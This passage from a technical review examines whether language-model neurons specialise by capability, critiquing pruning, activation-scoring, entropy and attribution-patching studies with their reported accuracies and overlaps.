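Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 59.4% to 58.5% with 20% removed, and to 47.0% with 50% removed. FLAP, which uses the same score but a single pruned network for every task, reached 54.5% and 38.9% with the same allocation of pruning between layers. Choosing by task therefore seems to help. But methods such as FLAP usually choose neurons using general text, whereas SEAP's samples included questions and answers in several prompt formats, so some of the gain may come from matching the format of the tests. A single network pruned on a mixture of all five categories would have been a fairer comparison.

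Scores fell much more on tasks that require the model to write an answer. With only 20% removed, LLaMA2-7B's score fell from 14.1% to 8.9% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and from 23.2% to 16.6% on MBPP, the Python test. So a fixed set for all of mathematics seems to leave out much of what particular problems need.

GRIFFIN left out half of the same model's feed-forward neurons and lost 1.5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, according to Ma and colleagues. SEAP lost 17.5 points on that test at 50%. Choosing neurons for a prompt rather than for a task doesn't account for the whole gap, because SEAP also removed attention heads and GRIFFIN left out neurons only after the model had read the prompt.

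Liang and colleagues also pruned the model using one of 14 datasets at a time to select neurons, then measured its accuracy on the others. Selecting neurons with a dataset from the same category as the test generally reduced accuracy less than using one from another category. In several cases, it worked as well as using the test's own dataset, or better. This is stronger evidence that something recurs within a kind of task than high accuracy on the datasets used for selection. However, they don't report how much the sets of neurons kept for different categories overlap, so two sets could share nearly all their neurons and still differ enough to affect accuracy.

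### Neurons that are active in every task

Some neurons are strongly active on most inputs, whatever the task. These resident neurons recur more reliably than any others, but their activity doesn't help distinguish coding from translation. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found that a very small number of such neurons, which they call keystone neurons, can be essential to everything a model does.

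Their use of "neuron" is broader than usual. It covers a row or column of any projection matrix, including those in attention, so Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons by their count instead of 458,752. They find keystone neurons in two stages:

1. They give the model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a multilingual task. They average each neuron's absolute activation over the response, take the most active neurons in each matrix for each prompt, and keep only those that appear on all four lists.
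2. They rank the remaining neurons by activation and switch off a growing share from the top, testing the model each time, until its abilities collapse.

The second stage accepts a set of neurons only if removing it is disastrous, so that result is true by definition. The study adds that such a set can be very small, with 30 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 90 in the instruction-tuned version, or 0.007% of the total. Four other groups of prompts gave nearly the same 90. The number is less stable between versions of a model. Mixtral 8x7B has 151 keystone neurons before instruction tuning and 6,400 after, though the procedure's coarse steps may account for part of that difference.

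The table shows how the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed when Ji and colleagues set these outputs to zero. MMLU tests general knowledge, MATH500 tests mathematics, MGSM tests mathematics in several languages, and EvalPlus tests coding.

| | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
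| 90 random neurons off | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.8 |

When neurons were removed at random, all four scores fell to zero only after about 144,000 were gone, more than a tenth of the total. Replacing each keystone neuron's activation with its average over a response was as harmful as replacing it with zero. The keystone neurons therefore carry information that changes from token to token, even though their activity varies relatively little.

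A score of zero on MMLU suggests that the model no longer produces answers in the required form, since guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The model probably hasn't lost all its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons also reduced all four scores to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the damaged model could still predict text fairly well. The experiment shows that these neurons are necessary for usable answers, but it can't show that they store mathematics or coding.

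Retraining the same neurons can also improve more than one ability, so a gain on one task does not show that the neurons are specialised for it. Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's keystone neurons on 10,000 mathematics problems, and the model's MATH500 score rose from 49.6% to 51.2%. In a separate run, they trained the same neurons to recognise unsafe requests, and accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8%.

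### Why a list of active neurons needs a contrast

Resident neurons appear near the top of any list of "the most active neurons for coding", because they are among the most active neurons for everything. Consider four neurons with these average absolute activations:

| Neuron | Coding | Translation | Summarisation | Coding minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
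| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.55 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 | −1.25 |

Neuron A is the most active in coding and C is the third most active, but neither responds to coding in particular. Switching off A might ruin the model's code, but it would probably ruin its translations too. The last column compares coding with the other tasks, and only B stands out. Xiao and colleagues use a similar comparison in their functionality score, where a neuron scores well only if it is more active on prompts that need a capability than on prompts that don't.

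Ranking neurons by the simple difference in the table still favours those with large activations. A neuron that averages 40 in coding and 36 elsewhere has a difference of 4, so it ranks above neuron B, although it is only 11% more active in coding. Dividing the difference by the neuron's usual variation between prompts reduces this problem.

Selecting neurons by contrast can also produce false positives. If each of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward neurons had a 1% chance of passing the test by luck, about 4,600 would pass even if none had anything to do with coding. Checking the list on new prompts would remove most of these, but not neurons that respond to indentation or to a prompt's heading, unless the comparison prompts had the same indentation and heading.

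Contrasting coding with other tasks also leaves out neurons that coding needs but shares with those tasks. If A is a keystone neuron, B can't produce working code without it. A list made by contrast may therefore be specific to coding but not enough to produce working code on its own. Adding everything else that coding needs would bring in much of what translation needs.

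## Can neurons tied to a capability be found from their activations?

Activation values can identify neurons that are reliably more active on coding prompts than on other prompts. Xiao and colleagues found such neurons in most layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. When they set the neurons for one capability to zero, the model's predictions usually worsened more on text of that kind than on other text. It is less certain that the model uses these neurons to write code or translate, because they may respond to the vocabulary, layout or language that such prompts share.

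### How the functionality score works

The search starts from labelled prompts. Xiao and colleagues built their coding category from nine labels in Infinity-Instruct, such as "SQL Programming" and "Code Comments", and their translation category from five. Some of the boundaries are debatable, such as counting "Geometry Knowledge" as knowledge rather than mathematics. As in the masking test, they used 1,000 prompts for each of the seven capabilities.

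For each prompt, they average a neuron's absolute activation values over the prompt's l tokens:

Ā = (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₗ|) / l

A neuron with activations of −3, 1 and 2 on a three-token prompt averages 2. To score the neuron for coding, they rank the prompts by this average and calculate average precision, a standard measure of how well a ranking puts the wanted items first. The precision at rank k is the share of the top k prompts that require coding. The functionality score is the mean of the precisions at the ranks where a coding prompt appears:

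FuncScore(n, f) = (1/P) × Σ (number of f prompts in the top k) / k, over the ranks k that hold an f prompt

n is the neuron, f is the capability and P is the number of prompts that require f. The table ranks five invented prompts, two of which require coding.

| Rank | Prompt | Average activation | Requires coding | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort a list in Python | 2.0 | Yes | 1/1 |
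| 2 | Translate a menu into French | 1.4 | No | |
| 3 | Correct an SQL query | 1.1 | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | Write a short story | 0.3 | No | |
| 5 | Explain a tax law | 0.2 | No | |

The score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if the two coding prompts came first and 0.33 if they came last. A random order of five prompts scores 0.59 on average. For a long list, the average is close to the share of prompts that require the capability. If 7,000 prompts are divided equally between seven capabilities, that share is 1/7, or about 0.14.

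A neuron equally active on all seven kinds of prompt scores about 0.14 for each, no matter how active it is. One that is equally active on coding and mathematics, and less active on everything else, scores about 0.5 for each of those two.

The score depends only on how a neuron's average activation ranks the prompts, which is a weakness because it ignores the size of the difference. A neuron that averages 9.1 on every coding prompt and 9.0 on every other prompt scores a perfect 1, the same as a neuron that averages 3 on coding prompts and 0 elsewhere. The first is a resident neuron, active on all the prompts, with a slight preference for coding. The score also ignores the length of the neuron's output weight vector, so a neuron can score highly while adding very little to the layer's output.

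### The neurons with the highest scores

In most layers of both models, the best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8. The best scores for the other four capabilities were lower but still well above chance. If every neuron ranked the 7,000 prompts at random, the best of the 14,336 neurons in a layer would score only about 0.16.

However, few neurons scored high. Scores fell steeply between the best neuron in a layer and the top 5% (about 717 neurons), and the average score in each layer was almost the same as that for random activations. Xiao and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of neurons is highly associated with each capability.

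They attribute the high scores for coding, mathematics and translation to text that looks very different from ordinary English. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that the scores measure ability. Even a simple word counter could recognise many of these prompts from their brackets, equations or Chinese characters. Prompts about ethics, general knowledge and creative writing share more vocabulary, so a low score for ethics might mean only that ethical questions are harder to recognise from their wording.

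### Removing the top 5%

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the high-scoring neurons. For each capability, they set the activations of the top 5% of neurons (about 22,900) to zero. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the data from all seven capabilities. They report the relative rise, (perplexity after − perplexity before) / perplexity before. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If those probabilities fall to 1/5, perplexity rises to 5, an increase of 25%.

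Removing the neurons tied to a capability generally raised perplexity more on data for that capability than on the other data. The number of neurons removed was the same for every capability, so it can't explain this pattern. The two exceptions were the knowledge neurons in Llama and the translation neurons in Mistral, where removal also substantially damaged all the other capabilities.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that resident neurons were among those removed in the two exceptions. A score based only on ranking would not exclude them. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It first excluded neurons common to several tasks, and found that the remaining neurons mainly affected their own task. But excluding shared neurons makes a clean separation between tasks more likely, whatever the model's structure.

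It isn't clear why the problem would affect knowledge in one model and translation in the other. Knowledge had relatively low scores, so its top 5% might easily include neurons with only a slight preference for it. This explanation fits Mistral less well, because translation was among the three highest-scoring capabilities.

Even the results that fit the pattern partly reflect how the neurons were selected. Coding neurons are, by definition, more active on coding prompts than on others, so setting them to zero usually changes the layer's output more on coding text. A larger change tends to do more damage, even if the neurons have no special role in coding. One could reply that the search was meant to find neurons with a large and useful effect on coding text. A comparison with neurons that are equally active on coding text but just as active on other text would help to separate the two explanations.

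The size of the set also matters. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons associated with grammar in a model with the same number of feed-forward neurons as Llama-3-8B. This changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Xiao and colleagues removed sets more than four times as large. A set of 22,900 neurons could contain many small groups with different functions, so damage from removing all of them doesn't show that they work together.

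### Zero as a replacement

Setting a neuron to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zero is normal for a neuron that is nearly inactive except on code, but abnormal on any text for a resident neuron. The damage from removing a resident neuron might therefore come more from the abnormal value than from the loss of information.

Experiments on keystone neurons, the few resident neurons whose removal makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct useless, partly test whether the damage comes from setting neurons to zero. Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and weight matrix, and the model still collapsed completely. Zeroing was therefore not the only cause of the damage, though a random neuron's output may be just as inappropriate in that position. Xiao and colleagues used only zeroing, so the general damage in their two exceptions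 could come from the zeros themselves or from the loss of the neurons.

### How much the sets overlap

To test whether the model divides into regions, Xiao and colleagues compared the top 5% of neurons for each pair of capabilities. Two random sets of this size would have a similarity of 0.05, which suggests that they measured similarity as the share of one set that also appears in the other. In a single layer, two random sets of 717 neurons would have about 36 in common.

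Xiao and colleagues report much higher values on the diagonal of their comparison table than off it, and conclude that different capabilities have distinctly different neurons. But each diagonal entry compares a set of neurons with itself, so it should be 1 whatever the set contains. Only the overlap between different capabilities, compared with chance, is informative. Translation and linguistics overlapped more than chance, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to translation requiring correct grammar.

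The scoring method also reduces overlap between the sets. With 1,000 prompts per capability, a neuron that is more active on every coding prompt than on any other prompt can score at most 0.31 for translation. The best neurons for one capability are therefore unlikely to be among the best for another. The method can still detect sharing between a few capabilities, since a neuron shared by two can score about 0.5 for both. But it misses neurons shared by all seven, because a neuron that is equally active on every kind of prompt scores at chance level and is left out of every set.

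The seven sets would contain only 35% of the model's neurons even if none of them overlapped, and coding presumably depends on some of the rest. The capabilities could therefore have distinct sets of selective neurons and still all use a large shared system. Xiao and colleagues leave accurately clustering neurons into groups to future work.

### Recognising a request and answering it

Xiao and colleagues define each example as a prompt with a response, but their functionality score averages activations over the prompt's tokens alone. It therefore measures activity while the model reads a request for code, before it has written any. The score also does not depend on whether the reply was correct, so a model that recognised every programming question but answered all of them wrongly could have neurons with perfect coding scores.

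A neuron's average activation over a prompt can also depend on the prompt's length. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 100 on the first token and 0 on the rest. It averages 10 on a ten-token prompt and 1 on a hundred-token prompt. If translation requests were usually the shortest prompts, this neuron would score highly for translation without responding to translation itself.

Recognising a request is still part of carrying it out. A model can't answer a question about Python without first representing that it is about Python, and neurons that do this early in the text could be necessary for everything that follows. The removal test is evidence that the high-scoring neurons affect the model's predictions rather than only indicating the topic. But the test also has trouble separating an ability from the material it is used on. Removing neurons that respond to Chinese would make Chinese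 text harder to predict whether or not the model was translating. Comparing translation into Chinese with ordinary conversation in Chinese could distinguish the two, as could comparing programming requests written in plain English with requests to proofread the comments in a program.

Excluding prompts that belong to several categories makes the scores easier to interpret. If half the coding prompts also required mathematics, a mathematics neuron could get a high coding score because of the overlap. But the exclusion also leaves out tasks that require several capabilities together, such as writing a program to solve an equation. An experiment could cover these tasks by selecting neurons on single-category prompts and then testing them on mixed ones. If the coding and mathematics neurons were both active on a numerical programming problem, and removing either set made the answer worse, there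 would be stronger evidence that they serve separate abilities.

Xiao and colleagues chose perplexity because their data consist of open-ended requests with no fixed format for a correct answer. Perplexity is reasonable for comparing damage across such different material, but it doesn't show whether the model can still do the task. Much of a program is predictable punctuation and repeated variable names, so a model can predict nearly all of it well and still write a program that fails because of one wrong comparison sign.

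### Activation-based selection and working code

A direct test of working programs gave poor results for a related method. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are specific to a programming language. They first tried language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a method that other researchers had developed for human languages. LAPE measures how often a neuron is active in each language and selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in one or a few of them. It measures that concentration by entropy:

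H = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

where qₖ is language k's share of the neuron's total activation frequency. A neuron that is active only in Java has an entropy of 0. One that is active equally often in five languages has an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.6.

Yin and colleagues switched off the neurons LAPE had selected and had the model write programs for HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages. They gave it three attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed all the tests. The table shows the success rates for three of the five languages.

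| Neurons switched off | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| "Java" neurons | 51.5% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| "Python" neurons | 39.4% | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| "JavaScript" neurons | 44.4% | 41.4% | 47.1% |

Removing the "Java" neurons slightly improved the model's Java, and removing the "JavaScript" neurons improved its JavaScript by six points. The "Python" neurons mattered more for Java and JavaScript than for Python. Small differences may be noise, but the overall pattern doesn't fit the idea that each set served its own language. Yin and colleagues got more selective damage when they used gradients as well as activations.

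This shows that a neuron can be selectively active on a kind of text without being needed to produce it. Some selective neurons may suppress the correct output, which would explain why removing them can help. The result doesn't show that the functionality score would fail the same test, because LAPE uses a different rule and the sets here were small (1,260 to 2,752 neurons per language). Programming languages also resemble each other much more than coding resembles creative writing.

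### Earlier work on pruning coding ability

The idea of locating coding ability by comparing activations is older than the study of Llama-3-8B. Earlier in 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove it from several models, including Meta's OPT and Galactica. Their aim was "machine unlearning", here meaning the removal of an unwanted skill while keeping the others. They scored each feed-forward neuron by a ratio:

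score = (mean |a| on code) / (mean |a| on other text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.30 on code and 0.05 on other text scores about 6. This ratio is better than a ranking at excluding resident neurons, since one that averages 9.1 on code and 9.0 elsewhere scores only about 1. But it treats averages of 0.003 and 0.0005 much like 0.30 and 0.05, if ε is small enough, although removing the weaker neuron would probably change very little.

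At each step, they removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores. One reason was that other parts of a model can take over a task when the original neurons are gone, and scores calculated only on the intact model would miss these backups. For "other text" they used the Pile, a large general collection, with most of its code filtered out.

As neurons were removed from the largest OPT model tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the next token fell faster on code than on general text. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and when the general fall reached 20%, the fall on code was about 80%. Perplexity on code rose 64-fold when perplexity on general text doubled. Coding was therefore much easier to damage than general prediction, but it never disappeared while everything else stayed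 intact. The loss grew fairly continuously as more neurons were removed, whereas a single self-contained group of coding neurons would more naturally have produced a sharp fall.

How well this worked depended on the model and on the part they pruned. For models with 1.3 or 1.4 billion parameters, the table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text. An attention neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output before the final projection.

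| Neurons removed | OPT | Galactica | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in OPT and Galactica, but not in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The developers of OPT and Galactica used dropout in the feed-forward layers, while those of Pythia did not use it at all. The three models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that dropout is the cause. Still, the Pythia result suggests that a search confined to feed-forward layers, like the one in Llama and Mistral, could miss much of the specialisation in some models.

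Separating Python from code in general was harder than separating code from ordinary text, as one would expect if similar skills share more neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their method removes knowledge of programming principles or the ability to handle text formatted like code. Because they tested next-token prediction and not working programs, their results don't settle the question.

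### Neurons for types of instruction

A later search used activation frequency with no contrast between tasks at the selection stage. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, collected 1,200 instructions of six types: classification, code, general questions, open-ended writing, mathematics and summarisation. Half came from existing datasets and half from an AI model, so that the results would not depend on a single source. For each instruction, they calculated how often each neuron's activation exceeded zero:

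frequency = (number of tokens on which the activation is above zero) / (number of tokens)

They then kept the neurons with the highest frequencies and called them instruction-specific. The name is misleading, because a neuron active on every token of every instruction would top every list. The rule also ignores the size of a positive activation, so a neuron with an activation of 0.01 on every token ranks above one with an activation of 5 on half of them.

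Zhang and colleagues found evidence of specialisation by comparing the lists for pairs of instructions in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2 and in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Lists for two instructions of the same type generally overlapped more than lists for two different types, especially for classification, summarisation, code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues divide the neurons into "general" ones that different types share and "unique" ones that distinguish them. Their result agrees with the finding in Llama-3-8B that activations carry information about the kind of request, and extends it to older models and a different selection rule.

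It does not settle whether the selected neurons respond to a text's format or help solve the problem. The neuron lists for classification and summarisation also overlapped heavily, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to shared skills. But the human-written instructions for both types came from the same source, the FLAN Collection, so shared phrasing is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues found most of the selected neurons in the early and late layers, with far fewer in the middle. They say the early layers process shallow features of the instruction and the late ones turn the result into output tokens. That would fit neurons that respond to the form of a text at least as well as neurons that solve the problem.

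They also compared the lists for the same instruction before and after a model was trained as a chatbot. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical lists.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Two lists of equal length share about 77% of their neurons at a similarity of 0.62, and about 55% at 0.38. Zhang and colleagues take the changes as further support for their method, since this training improves how well a model follows instructions. But the lists could change for many other reasons. The researchers also did not test what happens when the selected neurons are removed, so their claim that these neurons play a critical role in carrying out instructions is based only on correlation.

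### How stable a selection should be

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined a claim that a few neurons in a language model account for its tendency to make things up. They asked the model each question ten times, compared the questions it always answered correctly with those it never answered correctly, and discarded the rest. Their labels therefore depend on whether the model succeeds, unlike the functionality score.

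They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, the classifier used four to ten neurons, depending on the question set. It worked very well on biomedical questions but did only somewhat better than chance on questions from web searches.

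A classifier can work without identifying a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on random resamples of the same data gave lists with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.45 to 0.69.

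Switching the neurons off had a small effect. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues describe this as an effect beyond the random baseline, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy more than half as much, to 48.2%.

The functionality score avoids arbitrary choices between correlated neurons because it rates each neuron separately, so two near-duplicates would both score highly. A different collection of prompts could still change the list. The biomedical and trivia questions shared four hallucination neurons, far more than chance would produce from so many candidates, but the biomedical and web-search questions shared none. Xiao and colleagues scored neurons on Infinity-Instruct prompts, then used data from the same collection to measure the effects of removing neurons. Repeating the search with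 coding prompts from another source would show how many of the 22,900 coding neurons are tied to coding in general rather than to how one dataset's prompts are worded.

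## Do causal tests find separate neurons for separate abilities?

Causal tests change a neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model's answer. They find small sets of neurons that control narrow behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Related tasks share more of these neurons than unrelated tasks do, but even two tasks of the same kind don't share most of their important neurons. The usual tests compare two versions of a problem, so they can't detect neurons that do the same work in both.

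### Attribution patching

The tests start from two problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A researcher runs the model on the first problem, replaces one neuron's activation with its value on the second, and records how far the model's preference moves from 101 towards 102. This method, called activation patching, needs a separate run for every neuron, or 458,752 runs for one pair of problems in Llama-3-8B.

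Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

attribution of neuron i = (aᵢ on the original − aᵢ on the alternative) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

Here m measures how strongly the model favors the original answer. It is usually the logit of that answer (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) minus the alternative's logit. Running the model once on each problem gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, ∂m/∂aᵢ.

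| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on "86 + 15 =" | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| Activation on "86 + 16 =" | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Change | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution | 0 | 0.6 |

Neuron A would rank near the top of any list of active neurons, and a sparsity test might switch off neuron B, but only B helps the model choose 101 over 102. A model could therefore have thousands of strongly active neurons on a token when only a dozen determine which of two answers it gives. It could also have few active neurons, nearly all of which matter to that choice.

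A may still be needed despite its score of zero. To find neurons they could skip, Song and colleagues used an attribution score that multiplies the gradient by the whole activation, which amounts to comparing each neuron with zero. By that measure, A scores 18 and B scores 0.8. Comparing with zero estimates the effect of silencing a neuron, while comparing with another problem estimates which neurons distinguish the two problems.

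Both are estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If neuron B had no effect until its activation passed 0.35, the gradient at 0.4 would exaggerate the effect of changing the activation from 0.1 to 0.4. Integrated gradients, a slower method, reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

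Arora and colleagues used such methods to trace how the base version of Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used four sentence patterns. In the simplest, a phrase like "The parents" takes "are". In a harder one, "The athlete that the managers like" takes "does", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural. For each pattern, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selected neurons on 40 other pairs.

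They call the selected neurons a circuit and judge it by two measures. For both, they hold some neurons at their average activation over the dataset and let the others respond to the sentence. If m is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m when only the circuit responds − m when no neuron responds) / (m of the intact model − m when no neuron responds)

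Completeness has the same formula, except that the circuit's neurons stay at their averages and all the other neurons respond. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4 in the intact model, 0 when no neuron responds, 3.6 when only the circuit's neurons do, and 0.4 when only the other neurons do, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

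A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so a six-token sentence has about 2.8 million candidates, and the circuit contains 0.007% of them.

Earlier researchers had expected circuits made of neurons to be far larger than this, and many had turned to sparse autoencoders for that reason. Arora and colleagues attribute this expectation to two choices. The first was to treat coordinates of the layer's output vector as neurons, although each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Circuits made of activation values were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these coordinates.

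The second choice is the attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Using RelP closed the gap. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same result on the given sentence, then takes one gradient. It also corrects for the multiplication inside a gated neuron. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient so that the credits add up to 6.

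Using neurons also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But equal sparsity doesn't make neurons as easy to interpret as the autoencoder's features, and four sentence patterns are a narrow basis for a general comparison.

The 200 neurons still rely on the rest of the model. All the other neurons add their average output, which supplies whatever these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Attention presumably runs as usual too, since the circuit consists only of feed-forward neurons. The test didn't check whether the 200 neurons matter for anything besides agreement. The highest-scoring neurons also depend heavily on one another. When Arora and colleagues tried to keep only the important connections among the top 1,000, they needed about 100,000 of them to get faithfulness above 80%.

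### From Dallas to Austin

A second case from the same study comes closer to reasoning, because to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

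They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

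These neurons take part in separate steps, but their descriptions only partly match the labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The interpretation is also based on 23 neurons chosen for their descriptions from a set of 257 chosen for their effect. The two steps may therefore use neurons that also serve many other purposes.

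### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neither case shows whether different abilities use different neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They asked whether language models are divided like the human brain, which has separate networks for language, formal reasoning (including mathematics, logic and code), reasoning about other people, and reasoning about physical objects.

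Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning, eight in language, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. Each task consists of paired problems. In one physical task, a flashlight shines on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which reflects it. In one social task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels. The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The researchers used only pairs in which a model solved both problems.

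For each task, the study scored every feed-forward neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. It then compared the tasks' sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity.

They also tested the sets causally. They ran the model on one task and took the neurons chosen for a different task, then set those neurons to the values they take on an alternative version of the task being run. If the task being run relies on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. The table gives the average overlap between sets and the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

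| Domain of the chosen neurons | Overlap with the same domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

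The evidence for separate neurons is clearest for language. Changing language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20 points and on tasks in other domains by less than one. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The overall loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

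All six models showed the pattern. When Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

### How separate the sets are

The sets of high-scoring neurons for different domains are far from identical, but they overlap more than random sets would. Two random sets that each contain a share q of a model's neurons have an expected Jaccard similarity of about q / (2 − q), or 0.05% for q = 0.1%. The 3.0% similarity between domains is about 60 times that, and the 12.9% within domains is nearly 260 times. These ratios are too high, because the high-scoring neurons cluster in the middle and late layers, which makes chance overlap more likely. But even if they all lay within the same tenth of the model, the expected similarity would be only 0.5%.

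In Llama-3.1-70B, each set has 2,294 neurons. At the model's average overlaps, two tasks from the same domain share about 480 neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 147. Two randomly chosen sets of this size would be expected to share two or three.

Those 480 shared neurons are only 21% of each set, so nearly four-fifths of the most important neurons for an arithmetic task, for example, may be missing from the list for another formal reasoning task. If the tasks in each domain relied on one compact group of neurons, their lists should overlap far more. Averages over pairs also don't show whether the shared neurons are always the same. Every task in a domain might use a common core of 480 neurons, or each pair might share a different 480.

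The result also depends on how many neurons count as important. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap by chance | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
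| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

As the sets of neurons grow, the domains become harder to tell apart. Han and colleagues suggest that the specialised neurons rank first and that longer lists bring in neurons that many tasks share. They add that larger sets inevitably converge somewhat, but this can't explain much of the overlap. At a set size of 5%, domains overlap by 10.2 percentage points, and chance accounts for only 2.6 of them. At that size, changing the neurons for a task in one domain lowered accuracy on tasks in the others by nearly 17 points. Xiao and colleagues used the same set size in their activation-based search for capability neurons.

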